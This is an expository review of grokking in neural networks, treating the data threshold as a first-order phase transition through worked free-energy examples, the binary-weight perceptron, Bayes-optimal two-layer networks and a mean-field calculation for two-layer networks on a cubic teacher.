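# The data threshold for grokking as a first-order phase transition: what solvable models show

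## Grokking, its data threshold, and what makes a transition first-order

In machine learning, grokking is generalization that happens long after a neural network has fitted its training examples. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs match the labels in the training set. In grokking, the network soon answers every training example correctly, but for a long time it does no better than guessing on examples outside that set (the test examples). Then its test accuracy climbs fairly abruptly to near perfection. Below some training set size, the network fits its examples but does not generalize, at least not within the length of any training run tried so far.

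The standard task is addition modulo p, where p is usually a prime. The inputs are two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1, and the answer is the remainder when their sum is divided by p. For example, with p = 97 the pair (60, 50) has the answer 13. There are p² possible pairs, or 9,409 for p = 97. The network trains on a random fraction of the pairs and is tested on the rest.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported the effect on a dozen operation tables of this kind, including modular addition. They trained a small transformer with about 400,000 parameters, not counting its embeddings. Each number was represented by an abstract symbol, so the network had no information about order or size and had to fill in the blanks of the table from the entries it had seen. Their most dramatic run used division modulo 97, with half of the table for training. (Division modulo a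 prime p is closely related to addition, because it is subtraction modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed.) Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. They switched off weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights toward zero, for this run to show how late generalization can begin.

A sudden change when some quantity reaches a critical value can be compared to a phase transition in physics. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) calculated a case in which the change is first-order, like the boiling of water. Judging such a calculation requires knowing what trained networks do.

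### Six observed features

1. There is a critical training fraction. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used a simpler network than the transformer, with two layers, plain gradient descent (steps straight down the slope of the training error) and no weight decay. If the fraction was too small, even long training did not lead to generalization. The evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, because nobody can train forever. Gromov remarks that the critical fraction is hard to pin down, since the times near it become so long, and he could not exclude that plain gradient descent would eventually succeed with about 20% of the table.

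2. The delay grows as the fraction approaches the critical one from above. On a table of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that between 30% and 25% of the data each percentage point they removed added 40–50% to the median time to generalize. Over five points that compounds to a factor between five and eight. The time to fit the training set hardly changed. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, swept 384 settings of a small network on modular addition and division and fitted a much gentler law, in which the time to generalize falls as the 2.04th power of the fraction. At a fraction of 25% that law makes one percentage point cost about 8%. But the sweep had only four fractions, the lowest of them 30%, with one seed per setting and a ceiling of 150,000 steps, and the fit covers only runs that generalized. A divergence at a threshold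 had little chance to show up in it.

3. The change sharpens as the modulus grows. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, trained one fixed transformer on addition for 13 primes from 53 to 251, with 50 runs per setting. They measured how strongly the network's internal activity concentrates in a few directions. This quantity goes from low to high as the training fraction rises, and the larger the prime, the narrower the range of fractions over which it does so. They find the turn near one shared fraction for all sizes, whereas Gromov reports a critical fraction that falls with p in his network.

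4. The threshold moves with weight decay and with width (the number of units per layer). Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data that the permutation task needed, compared with most other changes to training. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), one-layer transformers with larger hidden layers reached near-perfect test accuracy with fewer examples. More weight decay does not always help. In a 12,000-weight transformer, Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, saw the share of successful runs rise from 20% to 90% as weight decay increased, and then collapse to zero.

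5. Near the threshold some random seeds generalize and others do not. (The seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples.) Ootani trained on the rule a·b + c·d modulo 10, which has 10,000 possible inputs. With 2,000 examples 4 of 10 seeds generalized, and with 3,000 all ten did. A change in the number of processor threads, which alters nothing but the order of rounding errors, flipped the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds and left the overall success rate about where it was. The delay in these runs is brief, so they are marginal cases of grokking. Part of the seed dependence also belongs to the training recipe: in *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023), the spread between seeds in the time a transformer took to learn modular addition disappeared with layer normalization (a rescaling of activity inside the network) and a lower learning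 rate.

6. A trained network can lose generalization when its data are cut. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trained a one-layer transformer on the complete addition table modulo 113 and then continued training on a small part of it. Below a certain size of the remaining set, test accuracy fell to near zero. They call this ungrokking. Nothing new displaces the old material here, since the experiment only removes examples. It is a different event from the collapse in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), which occurs on the original, uncut training set after some ten million steps without weight decay.

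### Order parameter, control parameter, free energy

An order parameter is a number that distinguishes two phases, as density does for water and steam. For a network, a useful order parameter would be zero when the weights carry no trace of the rule and large when they do. The easiest way to get one is to study a teacher-student model, in which a known rule or network, the teacher, provides the labels and the network in training is the student. One can then compute the overlap m between the student's weights and the teacher's. Rubin and colleagues use this overlap, taken neuron by neuron, in one of their two models. The control parameter is the quantity one varies to cross the transition, which is temperature for water and here mostly the number of training examples.

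The free energy connects the two, and it needs a probability distribution over weights. Suppose that training follows the slope of the loss (the total error on the training examples) and of the weight-decay penalty, and that every step also adds a small random kick. After unlimited time the probability of finding the network at weights θ settles to

P(θ) ∝ exp( −[ L(θ) + (γ/2)·|θ|² ] / T ),

where L is the loss, γ the strength of weight decay and T the strength of the noise. This is the equilibrium posterior. The word "posterior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where the same formula results from a bell-shaped prior belief about the weights, of variance T/γ, after an update on the data.

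In a large system, the total probability of all weight settings with the same overlap m takes the form exp(−N·f(m)), where N measures the size of the system (often the number of inputs) and f is the free energy per unit of size. The most probable value of m is the one that minimizes f, which depends on how well the settings with a given m fit the data and how many such settings there are. With few examples, m = 0 is the most probable state because far more settings fit the labels without the rule than with it. Each additional example eliminates some of the settings that fit by accident but none that implement the rule, so the amount of data acts as a control parameter.

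### A worked example

The textbook free energy with a first-order transition is

f(m) = a·m² − b·m⁴ + c·m⁶,

with b and c positive. Only even powers appear, which means that m and −m are equally good. Let a be the control parameter, and let it fall as the training set grows.

With x = m², f = x·(a − b·x + c·x²), which is always zero at m = 0. A second minimum is equally low when the expression in brackets touches zero without crossing it, which happens when b² = 4ac, at m² = b/(2c). For a slightly larger a, the most probable state is m = 0, and for a slightly smaller a it is close to m = √(b/(2c)). The most probable m jumps between these values without passing through those in between. This jump defines a first-order transition, and it happens because a second minimum, already separate from the first, becomes the lowest.

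The second minimum exists before it becomes the lowest. Setting the slope of f to zero gives, apart from m = 0, the equation 3c·x² − 2b·x + a = 0, which has real solutions only if b² ≥ 3ac. So the second minimum appears at a = b²/(3c) and draws level only at the smaller value a = b²/(4c). The state m = 0, for its part, remains a local minimum as long as a is positive. With b = 2 and c = 1 the numbers are simple:

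| Value of a | State m = 0 | State with m above zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| above 4/3 | the only minimum | absent |
| between 4/3 and 1 | most probable | metastable, m from 0.82 to 1 |
| exactly 1 | level | level, m = 1 |
| between 1 and 0 | metastable | most probable, m from 1 to 1.15 |
| below 0 | unstable | the only minimum, m above 1.15 |

A metastable state is locally stable but no longer the most probable one. At a = 1, a ridge of height 4/27 at m² = 1/3 separates the minima, and a system that relies on random kicks to cross it needs a time that grows roughly as exp(N·4/27). This factor is about 2.7 million for N = 100 and seven trillion for N = 200. Large systems therefore stay in metastable states practically forever, as very clean water stays liquid somewhat above its boiling point.

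At a = 1 the two phases coexist. Among many independent networks sampled from the equilibrium posterior there, half sit near m = 0 and a quarter each near m = 1 and m = −1. The well at m = 0 is wider than the other two, which offsets there being only one of it. Slightly to either side of a = 1, nearly all the networks are in one phase.

The same table implies hysteresis. Suppose the system starts at m = 0 with little data, and examples are added too quickly for it to cross the ridge. It stays at m = 0 past a = 1 until that minimum vanishes at a = 0, where m jumps to 1.15. If examples are then removed, the system stays in the state with the rule until a = 4/3, where m has shrunk to 0.82, and then drops back to m = 0. The transition therefore appears to lie at a = 0 when data is added and at a = 4/3 when data is removed. Given unlimited time, the system would switch at the equilibrium value,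 a = 1, in both directions, so hysteresis is an effect of limited time.

Changing a sign and dropping the last term gives a continuous transition, with f(m) = a·m² + b·m⁴ and b again positive. While a is positive, the only minimum is m = 0. When a becomes negative, the minimum moves continuously away from zero as m = √(−a/2b). No second minimum ever competes with the first, so there is no metastable state, coexistence or hysteresis. A continuous transition is marked by slow relaxation. The slope near m = 0 is 2a·m, so under plain downhill motion a small displacement decays as exp(−2a·t), and the relaxation time 1/(2a) diverges as a goes to zero. In the first-order example, the well at m = 0 still has curvature well above zero at coexistence, so the system settles quickly inside it, and the long wait is to cross the ridge.

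All of this holds for very large N. In a finite system the jump is smoothed out because the less probable state keeps some share of the probability. In the example with b = 2 and c = 1, the free energy at m = 1 is exactly a − 1, so close to the transition the odds of the state with the rule against the state without it are roughly exp(−N·(a − 1)). Its share climbs from 10% to 90% as a falls by about 4.4/N, which is 0.044 for N = 100 and 0.0044 for N = 1,000. Averaged over many runs, m follows a smooth S-shaped curve that becomes a step only as N grows. Continuous transitions are also smooth at finite size, as are changes that never become transitions, so Bi and colleagues insist that a steep curve at one size proves nothing. They recommend finite-size scaling, which compares several sizes to see whether and how the change keeps sharpening. If it stops sharpening beyond some size, it is a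 smooth crossover. Single runs distinguish a first-order transition, where they fall into two separate groups at coexistence, from a continuous one, where they spread around one value.

Coexistence would produce mixed outcomes among seeds, but such outcomes are weak evidence for it. Varma and colleagues found that the seed affects the kind of solution a network reaches, and that this in turn affects the critical dataset size. If each run has its own threshold, a training set near the average threshold will be large enough for some runs and too small for others, whether or not the transition is first-order.

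### The most probable solution and the time to reach it

The free energy determines which solution is most probable at a given data size, but not how long training takes to reach it. Most published thresholds mix the two. When Power and colleagues compared how much data different operations need, they recorded the best test accuracy within 100,000 steps. A threshold measured this way is the data size below which generalizing takes longer than the step limit. It would exist even if the generalizing solution were the most probable one at every data size they tried.

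The gap between the two can be large. Varma and colleagues estimate that the equilibrium threshold for addition modulo 113 lies well below the smallest training set on which anyone had shown grokking, and they note that the time to generalize rises faster than exponentially as data shrink. Their cutting experiment avoids this wait by starting with a network that already generalizes and testing whether the solution survives on less data. In the worked example, this corresponds to starting in the well at m = 1 and raising a. If the transition is first-order, the generalizing solution can survive as a metastable state below the equilibrium threshold. Cutting then underestimates the threshold and training from scratch overestimates it, so the equilibrium value lies between the two estimates. Without hysteresis, the estimates should agree, given enough time.

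Stronger weight decay clearly moves the threshold measured within a fixed training budget, but it may not move the equilibrium threshold. When Varma and colleagues cut the training data at different strengths of weight decay, the curves of test accuracy against remaining data nearly coincided. They had predicted this because, in their account, the balance between memorizing and generalizing depends on whether there is weight decay but not on how strong it is. The simplest reading is that stronger weight decay speeds up the change without moving the equilibrium threshold. That can't be the rule for every model, because in the calculation by Rubin and colleagues, which concerns equilibrium only, changing the noise or width is enough to trigger the transition at a fixed number of examples.

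Even very long runs may not be at equilibrium. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the threshold. At least six ended with intermediate test accuracy. Many others stayed there for millions of epochs (passes through the training set) before they generalized fully. The team guesses that with more training, the accuracy of many of the remaining runs would also have changed.

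Unlike the noisy training that leads to the equilibrium posterior, ordinary gradient descent without noise never crosses a ridge. In the worked example, a run that starts at a tiny overlap m₀ makes no progress until a turns negative, even though the state with the rule has been more probable since a = 1. Once a is negative, the overlap grows at first as m₀·exp(2|a|·t), so it takes a time of about ln(1/m₀)/(2|a|) to become sizeable. That time diverges as a approaches zero from below. A diverging delay near a threshold therefore can't by itself show whether the free energy is first-order or continuous.

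### What "solvable" means

A model of grokking is solvable when its behaviour follows from a formula, or from a few equations with few unknowns, without a training run. Researchers have solved for different things. Rubin and colleagues solve for the equilibrium posterior, which they reduce to an equation in one or two unknown numbers. Gromov solves for the weights of a two-layer network that performs modular addition, writing them as cosines with suitable phases. This formula shows that a generalizing solution exists and what it looks like, but not how much data training needs to find it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a review, describes linear estimators and simple classifiers whose entire course of training can be derived, so that the grokking time follows from the sample size, the regularization (such as weight decay) and the geometry of the problem. *Towards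 Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) instead gives a simplified theory of how a network's internal representation of its inputs becomes organized, which predicts, in a toy setting, how learning depends on the size of the training set.

Nearly all of these solutions let some size go to infinity, and the result can depend on which limit is taken. In the kernel limit of very wide networks, each hidden weight moves so little during training that the hidden features stay as random as they were at the start. The network then acts as a linear model on fixed features, which is easy to solve exactly. However, Gromov states that networks in this limit do not grok modular tasks, and according to *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) they cannot generalize on modular addition without training on a constant fraction of all p² pairs, however large p becomes. Networks of any width can still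 adapt their hidden weights to the task (feature learning) if the output is divided by the width, as in Gromov's model, instead of by the square root of the width, as in the kernel limit.

The kind of solution also limits which observations a model can explain. An equilibrium calculation can locate a threshold and determine whether the order parameter jumps there. It cannot predict a grokking delay, and neither can a formula for the final weights, because neither describes how the network changes during training.

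## The perceptron with binary weights: an exact first-order transition in the number of examples

The simplest network in which more data alone causes a first-order jump is a single-layer network, or perceptron, whose weights are all +1 or −1. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight and outputs the sign of the sum. A teacher perceptron with binary weights w₀ labels random inputs, and a student perceptron has to find w₀ among the 2^N possible weight vectors. Györgyi (1990) and Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, used methods from statistical physics to predict that the student's test error falls abruptly to zero once the training set passes a certain size.

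The order parameter is the overlap R = w·w₀/N, where w and w₀ are the weight vectors of the student and teacher and N is the number of weights. It equals 1 if the student matches the teacher and 0 if they agree on only half of the weights. Each perceptron splits the input space with a flat boundary, and the student and teacher disagree on inputs that lie between their boundaries. If the inputs favour no direction, the test error is the angle between w and w₀ divided by π, or ε = arccos(R)/π. An overlap of 0 gives an error of 50%, the same as guessing, and an overlap of 0.7 gives about 25%. The control parameter is α, the number of examples per weight. The student is drawn at random from all the weight vectors that label every training example correctly, which is the zero-noise limit of the equilibrium posterior.

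### Counting the students that survive the data

The transition follows from a count that Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, set out for this perceptron. A student that differs from the teacher in j weights has overlap R = 1 − 2j/N, and there are "N choose j" such students. For large N this number grows as exp(N·s(R)), where

s(R) = −((1+R)/2)·ln((1+R)/2) − ((1−R)/2)·ln((1−R)/2)

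is the entropy per weight. It is ln 2 at R = 0, where most students are, and 0 at R = 1, where the teacher is alone.

A student with error ε labels one random example correctly with probability 1 − ε, and all αN examples with probability (1 − ε)^(αN). Multiplying this by the number of students gives the average number of survivors at overlap R, which is exp(N·G(R)) with

G(R) = s(R) + α·ln(1 − arccos(R)/π).

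This is the free energy of the previous section with the sign reversed, so the most probable state is now the highest point of G. More data leaves the first term alone and makes the second more negative. At R = 1 both terms are zero for every α, because the teacher is a single vector and always survives. For small α, G also has a second maximum at some R below 1:

| Examples per weight α | R at the second maximum | Test error there | Height of G there |
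| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 41% | 0.390 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 33% | 0.157 |
| 1.245 | 0.61 | 29% | 0.065 |
| 1.448 | 0.70 | 25% | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.77 | 22% | −0.041 |

While the height is positive, wrong survivors exponentially outnumber the teacher, so a randomly chosen survivor is almost surely wrong. The height reaches zero at α ≈ 1.448, and above that value the average number of wrong survivors goes to zero as N grows. At the transition, the most probable overlap with the teacher jumps from 0.70 to 1, and the error drops from about 25% to zero.

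The jump skips the overlaps in between because G is negative near the teacher. At α = 1, for example, the wrong survivors all have errors between about 8% and 50%. The nearest wrong students have a single wrong weight and an error of about 2/(π√N), or 2% for N = 1,000. Because the training set grows in proportion to N, such a student makes on the order of √N mistakes on it on average. With 1,448 examples, each of the 1,000 nearest students survives with a probability of about e⁻²⁹, so the expected number of survivors among them is around 2·10⁻¹⁰. Allowing more wrong weights adds candidates, but at first not enough to make up for the extra mistakes.

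### The average training set and the typical one

This calculation, called annealed, averages the number of survivors over all possible training sets, and that average can be badly misleading. Suppose one training set in e^(0.1N) leaves e^(0.2N) wrong students and all the others leave none. The average is then e^(0.1N), which is enormous, although nearly every training set leaves only the teacher. Something similar happens in the perceptron because students with similar weights label most inputs alike, so if one survives a training set, the others tend to survive too. Haussler and colleagues identify this positive correlation as the weakness of the counting argument. At α = 1.3 and N = 1,000, the formula gives an average of about 10²⁰ wrong survivors.

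The number of survivors for a typical training set is found by averaging its logarithm, because a few unusual training sets cannot inflate that average. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, treat the annealed calculation as an approximation and use the replica method to get the exact answer. The replica method averages whole powers of a quantity (its square, cube and so on), extends the result to powers near zero, and derives the average logarithm from that. This extension has no general justification. For the binary perceptron, the method puts the transition at about 1.245 examples per weight, which according to Haussler and colleagues agrees with computer runs that tried every student for N up to 32.

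The annealed threshold is a rigorous upper bound because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Above 1.448 examples per weight, the probability that every student fitting the training set has zero error approaches 1 as N grows. Baum and Lyuu gave the first proof of perfect generalization in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, for more than 2.0821 examples per weight. Lyuu and Rivin lowered this bound to 1.44797 for inputs with ±1 entries in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*. They also showed that above this value the expected number of wrong survivors shrinks as 2^(−c√N) for some positive constant c, as the one-wrong-weight estimate suggests.

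The replica value itself waited for a proof until Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. Their theorem covers a large family of one-layer models with independent random inputs, in which the student knows the form of the rule and the distribution of the teacher's weights. In the limit of large N the free energy, again with the sign reversed, is the value of

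ψ(r) + α·Ψ(q) − r·q/2

after minimizing over r and then maximizing over the overlap q. The first function describes how well one can guess a single weight from a noisy reading of it with signal strength r. The second describes how predictable a single label is for a student with overlap q. The problem with N interacting weights thus shrinks to two problems with one unknown each. When Barbier and colleagues evaluate the formula for the binary perceptron, the transition comes out at 1.249, slightly above the older 1.245. The formula is proved, but the decimals rest on careful numerical integration without a formal error bound.

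A label carries at most one bit and the teacher's weights contain N bits, so no student can identify the teacher with fewer than N examples. The perceptron needs about 25% more than this minimum because its labels become partly predictable as the student improves, and so carry less than one bit each. The "symmetric door", a variant that outputs +1 if the absolute value of the sum exceeds a constant K, reaches the minimum when K makes the two labels equally frequent. The best possible student's accuracy then jumps from chance to 100% at α = 1.

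### Metastable students

Above the transition, the poor solution remains a local optimum of the replica free energy up to α ≈ 1.493. Barbier and colleagues studied generalized approximate message passing, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of every weight and repeatedly corrects all of them against the data. For large N, its overlap with the teacher follows a simple recursion, which stops only where the slope of the free energy is zero. From a poor start, the algorithm therefore gets stuck in the poor state as long as that state is a local optimum. Between α ≈ 1.249 and 1.493, the data determine the teacher completely, but the algorithm doesn't find it.

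Barbier and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that does better there and tend to believe that none exists, but this is a conjecture. Older work argued that metastable states persist to at least 1.628 and that algorithms based on random sampling would fail up to that point. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) credits four practical algorithms with solving the problem everywhere except between roughly 1.0 and 1.5.

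The metastable states are easiest to see when training is noisy. The review *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* describes the limit of very strong noise T, in which only the ratio α/T matters and the annealed calculation becomes exact. The free energy is then

f(R) = (α/T)·arccos(R)/π − s(R).

The best poor state has the same free energy as the teacher's state at α/T ≈ 1.70, where its error is about 30%, and it stays a local minimum until α/T ≈ 2.08. The teacher's state is a local minimum for any positive amount of data. The hysteresis is therefore asymmetric, because adding examples eventually moves a poor student into the teacher's state, but removing them never leads it out by small steps, at least when N is large. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) shows the same for noiseless perceptrons with a periodic output function, where the teacher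 is a maximum of the free entropy at every α. The networks that Varma and colleagues trained on a reduced addition table did lose the rule, so the perceptron is not a good model of them in this respect.

The binary perceptron also differs from a grokking network in a more basic way. Above the transition, the teacher is the only student that fits the training set, so no student can memorize the examples first and generalize later. Below the transition, many students fit the examples without having found the rule, but nothing drives a typical one toward it, however long one waits. Grokking requires memorizing and generalizing solutions to exist at the same data size, and something that drives the network from one to the other. The memorizing student is also unusual here, because at α = 1 it already gets two thirds of the test examples right.

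### What the binary weights contribute

If the teacher and student have continuous weights of fixed total length, the only change to the counting argument is that the entropy s(R) becomes ½·ln(1 − R²), the logarithm of the volume of weight vectors at overlap R. At R = 1 this is minus infinity, whereas for binary weights it was zero. The exact teacher is a single point with no volume, so it can never account for more of the volume than the students around it. For any other student that fits the data, there are always students slightly closer to the teacher that fit equally well.

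With θ for the angle between student and teacher, the second maximum of G now satisfies α = (π − θ)·cot θ. The right-hand side rises steadily as θ falls from 90° to zero, so each α has exactly one solution, and the error declines without a jump. The continuous student still has an error of about 31% at α = 1.448, where the annealed binary student becomes perfect, and about 9% at α = 10. For large α the error approaches 1/α. The prefactor depends on the annealed approximation, but the inverse law does not. *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* describes inverse power laws as the known behaviour of perceptrons with continuous weights. Barbier and colleagues likewise found a smooth curve for a perceptron in which some weights are zero and the rest continuous, for which message passing achieves the optimal error at every α.

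Weights with many allowed levels lie between binary and continuous weights. *Training a perceptron in a discrete weight space* reports that perceptrons whose weights have L levels still reach perfect learning, but that the number of examples they need grows without limit as L increases and their behavior approaches that of perceptrons with continuous weights.

Discrete weights are enough to cause a jump in this perceptron because they set the teacher apart from its nearest competitors, but other networks can jump with continuous weights. *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines* (Schwarze and Hertz, 1993) uses the replica method to study networks whose output is the majority vote of many hidden units. When the number of examples is proportional to the number of inputs, the error levels off at a nonzero value. When the number of examples is proportional to the much larger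 number of weights, the error drops discontinuously, for both continuous and binary weights.

### Two-layer networks near interpolation

*Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) returns to this second route with a more realistic network. The teacher has two layers, with d inputs and a hidden layer whose width k is proportional to d. The number of examples n grows as d², as does the number of weights. The student is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it knows the distribution of the teacher's weights and predicts with the average over the posterior, which gives the lowest possible mean error.

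The mechanism depends on the activation function, the curve that each hidden unit applies to its input. This curve has a linear part, a quadratic part and higher-order parts. With n of order d², the student learns the linear part perfectly and the quadratic part gradually, and for both it needs only certain combinations of the teacher's weights, not the weights of each hidden unit. The higher-order parts act as noise until the student's hidden units line up individually with the teacher's. Barbier and colleagues call this alignment specialization, and it sets in discontinuously when n/d² passes a critical value. With continuous weights, specialization requires an activation with higher-order parts, but with binary weights it occurs even for a purely quadratic activation.

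In one case with continuous (Gaussian) weights, ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise) and k = d/2, the transition occurs at n ≈ 5.54·d², or about 11 examples per hidden weight. For the simulated size of d = 150, this is about 125,000 examples. If the activation is an odd function, and so has no quadratic part, the error stays constant up to the transition and then drops suddenly.

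These results have not yet been proved. The calculation uses the replica method and assumes that the outputs of several students drawn from the posterior are jointly Gaussian, which Barbier and colleagues say they cannot prove. Their evidence is the close match with simulations. A follow-up by the same group, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), reports several transitions as the data increase. According to *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), which extends the approach to deeper networks, hidden units specialize together if their output weights are all equal and in sequence if they are unequal.

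Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, work out the sequence for activations without a quadratic part. Each hidden unit of the teacher is a feature with its own strength vᵢ, its weight in the output. The student picks up feature i when the signal-to-noise ratio (n/d)·vᵢ²/(Δ + ε) exceeds a threshold, where Δ is the variance of the label noise and ε here is the student's mean squared error. The overlap q with that feature is the value that maximizes

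λ·g(q) + q + ln(1 − q),

where λ is the signal-to-noise ratio and g depends on the activation. Near q = 0 the last two terms cost about q²/2. Leaving aside the linear part, which needs far less data, an activation without a quadratic part starts to pay only at q³. So q = 0 always remains a local maximum and the feature has to arrive in a jump. For a purely cubic activation, g(q) = q³, and the overlap goes from 0 to about 0.65 at λ ≈ 1.46. A quadratic part would pay at order q² and could make q = 0 unstable, which opens the way to a continuous transition.

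Because the ratio contains ε, learning each feature lowers the effective noise for the next one. If the feature strengths decay as a power law, the error falls in many small jumps that together look like a smooth power law in n. A whole network can therefore have a smooth learning curve even if its parts undergo first-order transitions. Nguyen and Barbier state that their derivation is heuristic, and they prove one of its two main assumptions only for features of equal strength.

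The simulations in these papers mostly test whether the specialized state exists, not whether training reaches it from a random start, since many start at or near the teacher's weights. In the January 2025 study, sampling methods that started elsewhere often stayed in the unspecialized state. When Adam, a standard training algorithm, found the specialized solution, the time it took appeared to grow exponentially with d. For teachers with continuous output weights, the tests were inconclusive about whether the search is hard. Such a long search is the closest these models come to a grokking delay, but it appears only in the simulations. Unlike a student that has only memorized its examples, the student in this delay has already learned the linear and quadratic parts of the rule.

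## A mean-field calculation for two-layer networks

In the binary perceptron, the whole network jumps from one solution to another, but Rubin and colleagues calculated a case in which single neurons jump. In a peer-reviewed ICLR 2024 paper, they studied two-layer networks with continuous weights on two tasks, a cubic polynomial and modular addition. Both layers adapt to the task, so these networks are outside the kernel limit. The calculation uses mean-field theory, in which each neuron responds to the average behaviour of all the others.

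### From noisy training to a single neuron

In the polynomial task, the network computes

f(x) = r₁·erf(w₁·x) + … + r_N·erf(w_N·x).

Here x is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, wᵢ holds the input weights of hidden neuron i, rᵢ is its output weight, and erf is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Training with squared error, weight decay and noise leads to the equilibrium posterior. The noise strength, earlier called T, is now called σ². Without data, weight decay and noise would give each input weight variance σ_w²/d and each output weight variance σ_a²/N.

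This posterior covers all weights at once, and it is hard to handle because the neurons affect each other through the shared output. If N is large and the output weights are small, though, no single neuron matters much to the output, and the average prediction f̄ barely differs from one posterior sample to the next. One can then integrate over the output weights, and what remains splits into N identical, independent distributions. Each neuron has input weights w with a probability proportional to exp(−S), where

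S = d·|w|²/(2σ_w²) − (σ_a²/(2Nσ⁴))·[ Σ (y − f̄)·erf(w·x) ]²

and the sum runs over the training examples with their labels y. Physicists call S the action. Its first term penalizes large weights. The second lowers S for neurons whose output correlates with the errors that the network still makes. The square makes the sign of this correlation irrelevant, since the output weight can be positive or negative.

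The errors y − f̄ depend on what the neurons typically compute, which depends on the errors, so one has to solve for both together. The feedback is negative because the errors shrink as the network learns, which weakens the second term for every neuron.

*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) also derives the splitting into independent neurons, for networks with several layers and a given training set. Whether training reaches the equilibrium posterior in reasonable time is less certain. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) note in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* that the weights may drift slowly among the many settings with near-zero loss. However, they find good support for equilibrium in quantities that sum over many neurons, such as the network's output, which settle about as fast as the loss does.

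### The cubic teacher

The labels come from the teacher y = z + ε·(z³ − 3z), where z = w*·x, w* is a fixed unit vector, and ε = −0.3. The linear and cubic parts are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs, so the network's error splits into b·z + c·(z³ − 3z). An untrained network has b = 1 and c = ε. A network in the kernel limit treats all cubic polynomials alike, so with input dimension d = 150 it would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part.

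Two more approximations reduce the action to one variable. The continuum approximation replaces the sum over the n training examples with n times the average over all possible inputs. And when d is large, the part of w perpendicular to the teacher has a nearly fixed length, so only the overlap Φ = w·w* matters. This is the order parameter. With σ_w² = ½, the value in the simulations, the action becomes

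S(Φ)/d = Φ² − (u/π)·s·(b − c·s)², with s = Φ²/(1 + Φ²) and u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN).

Rubin and colleagues call u the effective interaction. The input dimension d takes the place that system size had in the earlier examples.

The sign of c is important here. The teacher, 1.9z − 0.3z³, flattens out near z = 1.45, much as erf does, so a neuron that points along w* reduces the linear and the cubic error at once. In the formula, c is negative and the bracket therefore grows with the overlap. For small overlaps,

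S/d ≈ (1 − (u/π)·b²)·Φ² − (u/π)·b·(2|c| − b)·Φ⁴.

If b is smaller than 2|c|, the Φ⁴ term is negative, as in the sixth-order free energy of the first section, and separate wells can form on either side of Φ = 0. For a purely linear teacher, c = 0 and no separate well forms. The jump therefore requires a network that has learned a good share of the linear part (b below 0.6) but not yet the cubic part.

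One can find the transition by hand. The side wells draw level with the central one when u reaches

u_c = 27π·|c| / (4·(b + |c|)³).

Up to that point c stays at −0.3 for large d, and the loop between errors and neurons gives

b = 1 / (1 + g/(1 − (u/π)·b²)), with g = nσ_a²/(πσ²d).

(One matrix in the paper's appendix implies half this value of g, but the integrals printed beside it give the value used here.) The paper's settings are n = 3,000, d = 150, N = 700 and σ_a² = 8/N ≈ 0.0114, and the transition appears near σ² = 0.18. This gives

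u = 3,000² · 0.0114 / (0.18² · 150 · 700) ≈ 30.2,

which is the critical value that Rubin and colleagues report. With the same settings g ≈ 0.404, so b ≈ 0.294, and the formula for u_c yields 30.4. The side wells lie at Φ ≈ ±0.72, where the paper speaks of roughly ±1.

In an infinitely wide network, u would be zero and b would be 0.71. At the transition, b has already fallen to 0.29, although no neuron has jumped yet. The neurons' overlaps still follow a bell curve around zero, but the data have widened it, which helps the network learn the linear part. The paper calls this gradual adaptation Gaussian feature learning.

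Solving the definition of u for n gives a critical number of examples of σ²·√(u_c·dN/σ_a²). However, u_c depends on b, and b in turn depends on n/σ², so the square root alone is only a rough guide. The two formulas solved together give the following:

| Change to the paper's settings | Critical n |
| --- | --- |
| none | 3,000 |
| noise σ² doubled | 6,000 |
| width N doubled, σ_a² unchanged | 4,600 |
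| width N doubled, σ_a² = 8/N | 6,000 |
| σ_a² halved | 4,000 |

In this calculation, wider networks need more data. So do networks with stronger weight decay on the output weights, because at a given noise level stronger decay lowers σ_a². The transformer experiments in the first section show the opposite trends. Those experiments also reflect the speed of training, so they don't strictly contradict the calculation, but the calculation doesn't explain them.

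### The mixed phase

Neurons move into the side wells gradually as u increases, whereas in the textbook example the new state takes over as soon as the control parameter passes the transition. The move is gradual because neurons in the side wells reduce the errors b and c, and smaller errors raise those wells again. If too many neurons moved, the side wells would lie above the central one and neurons would return, so only enough move to keep the wells level.

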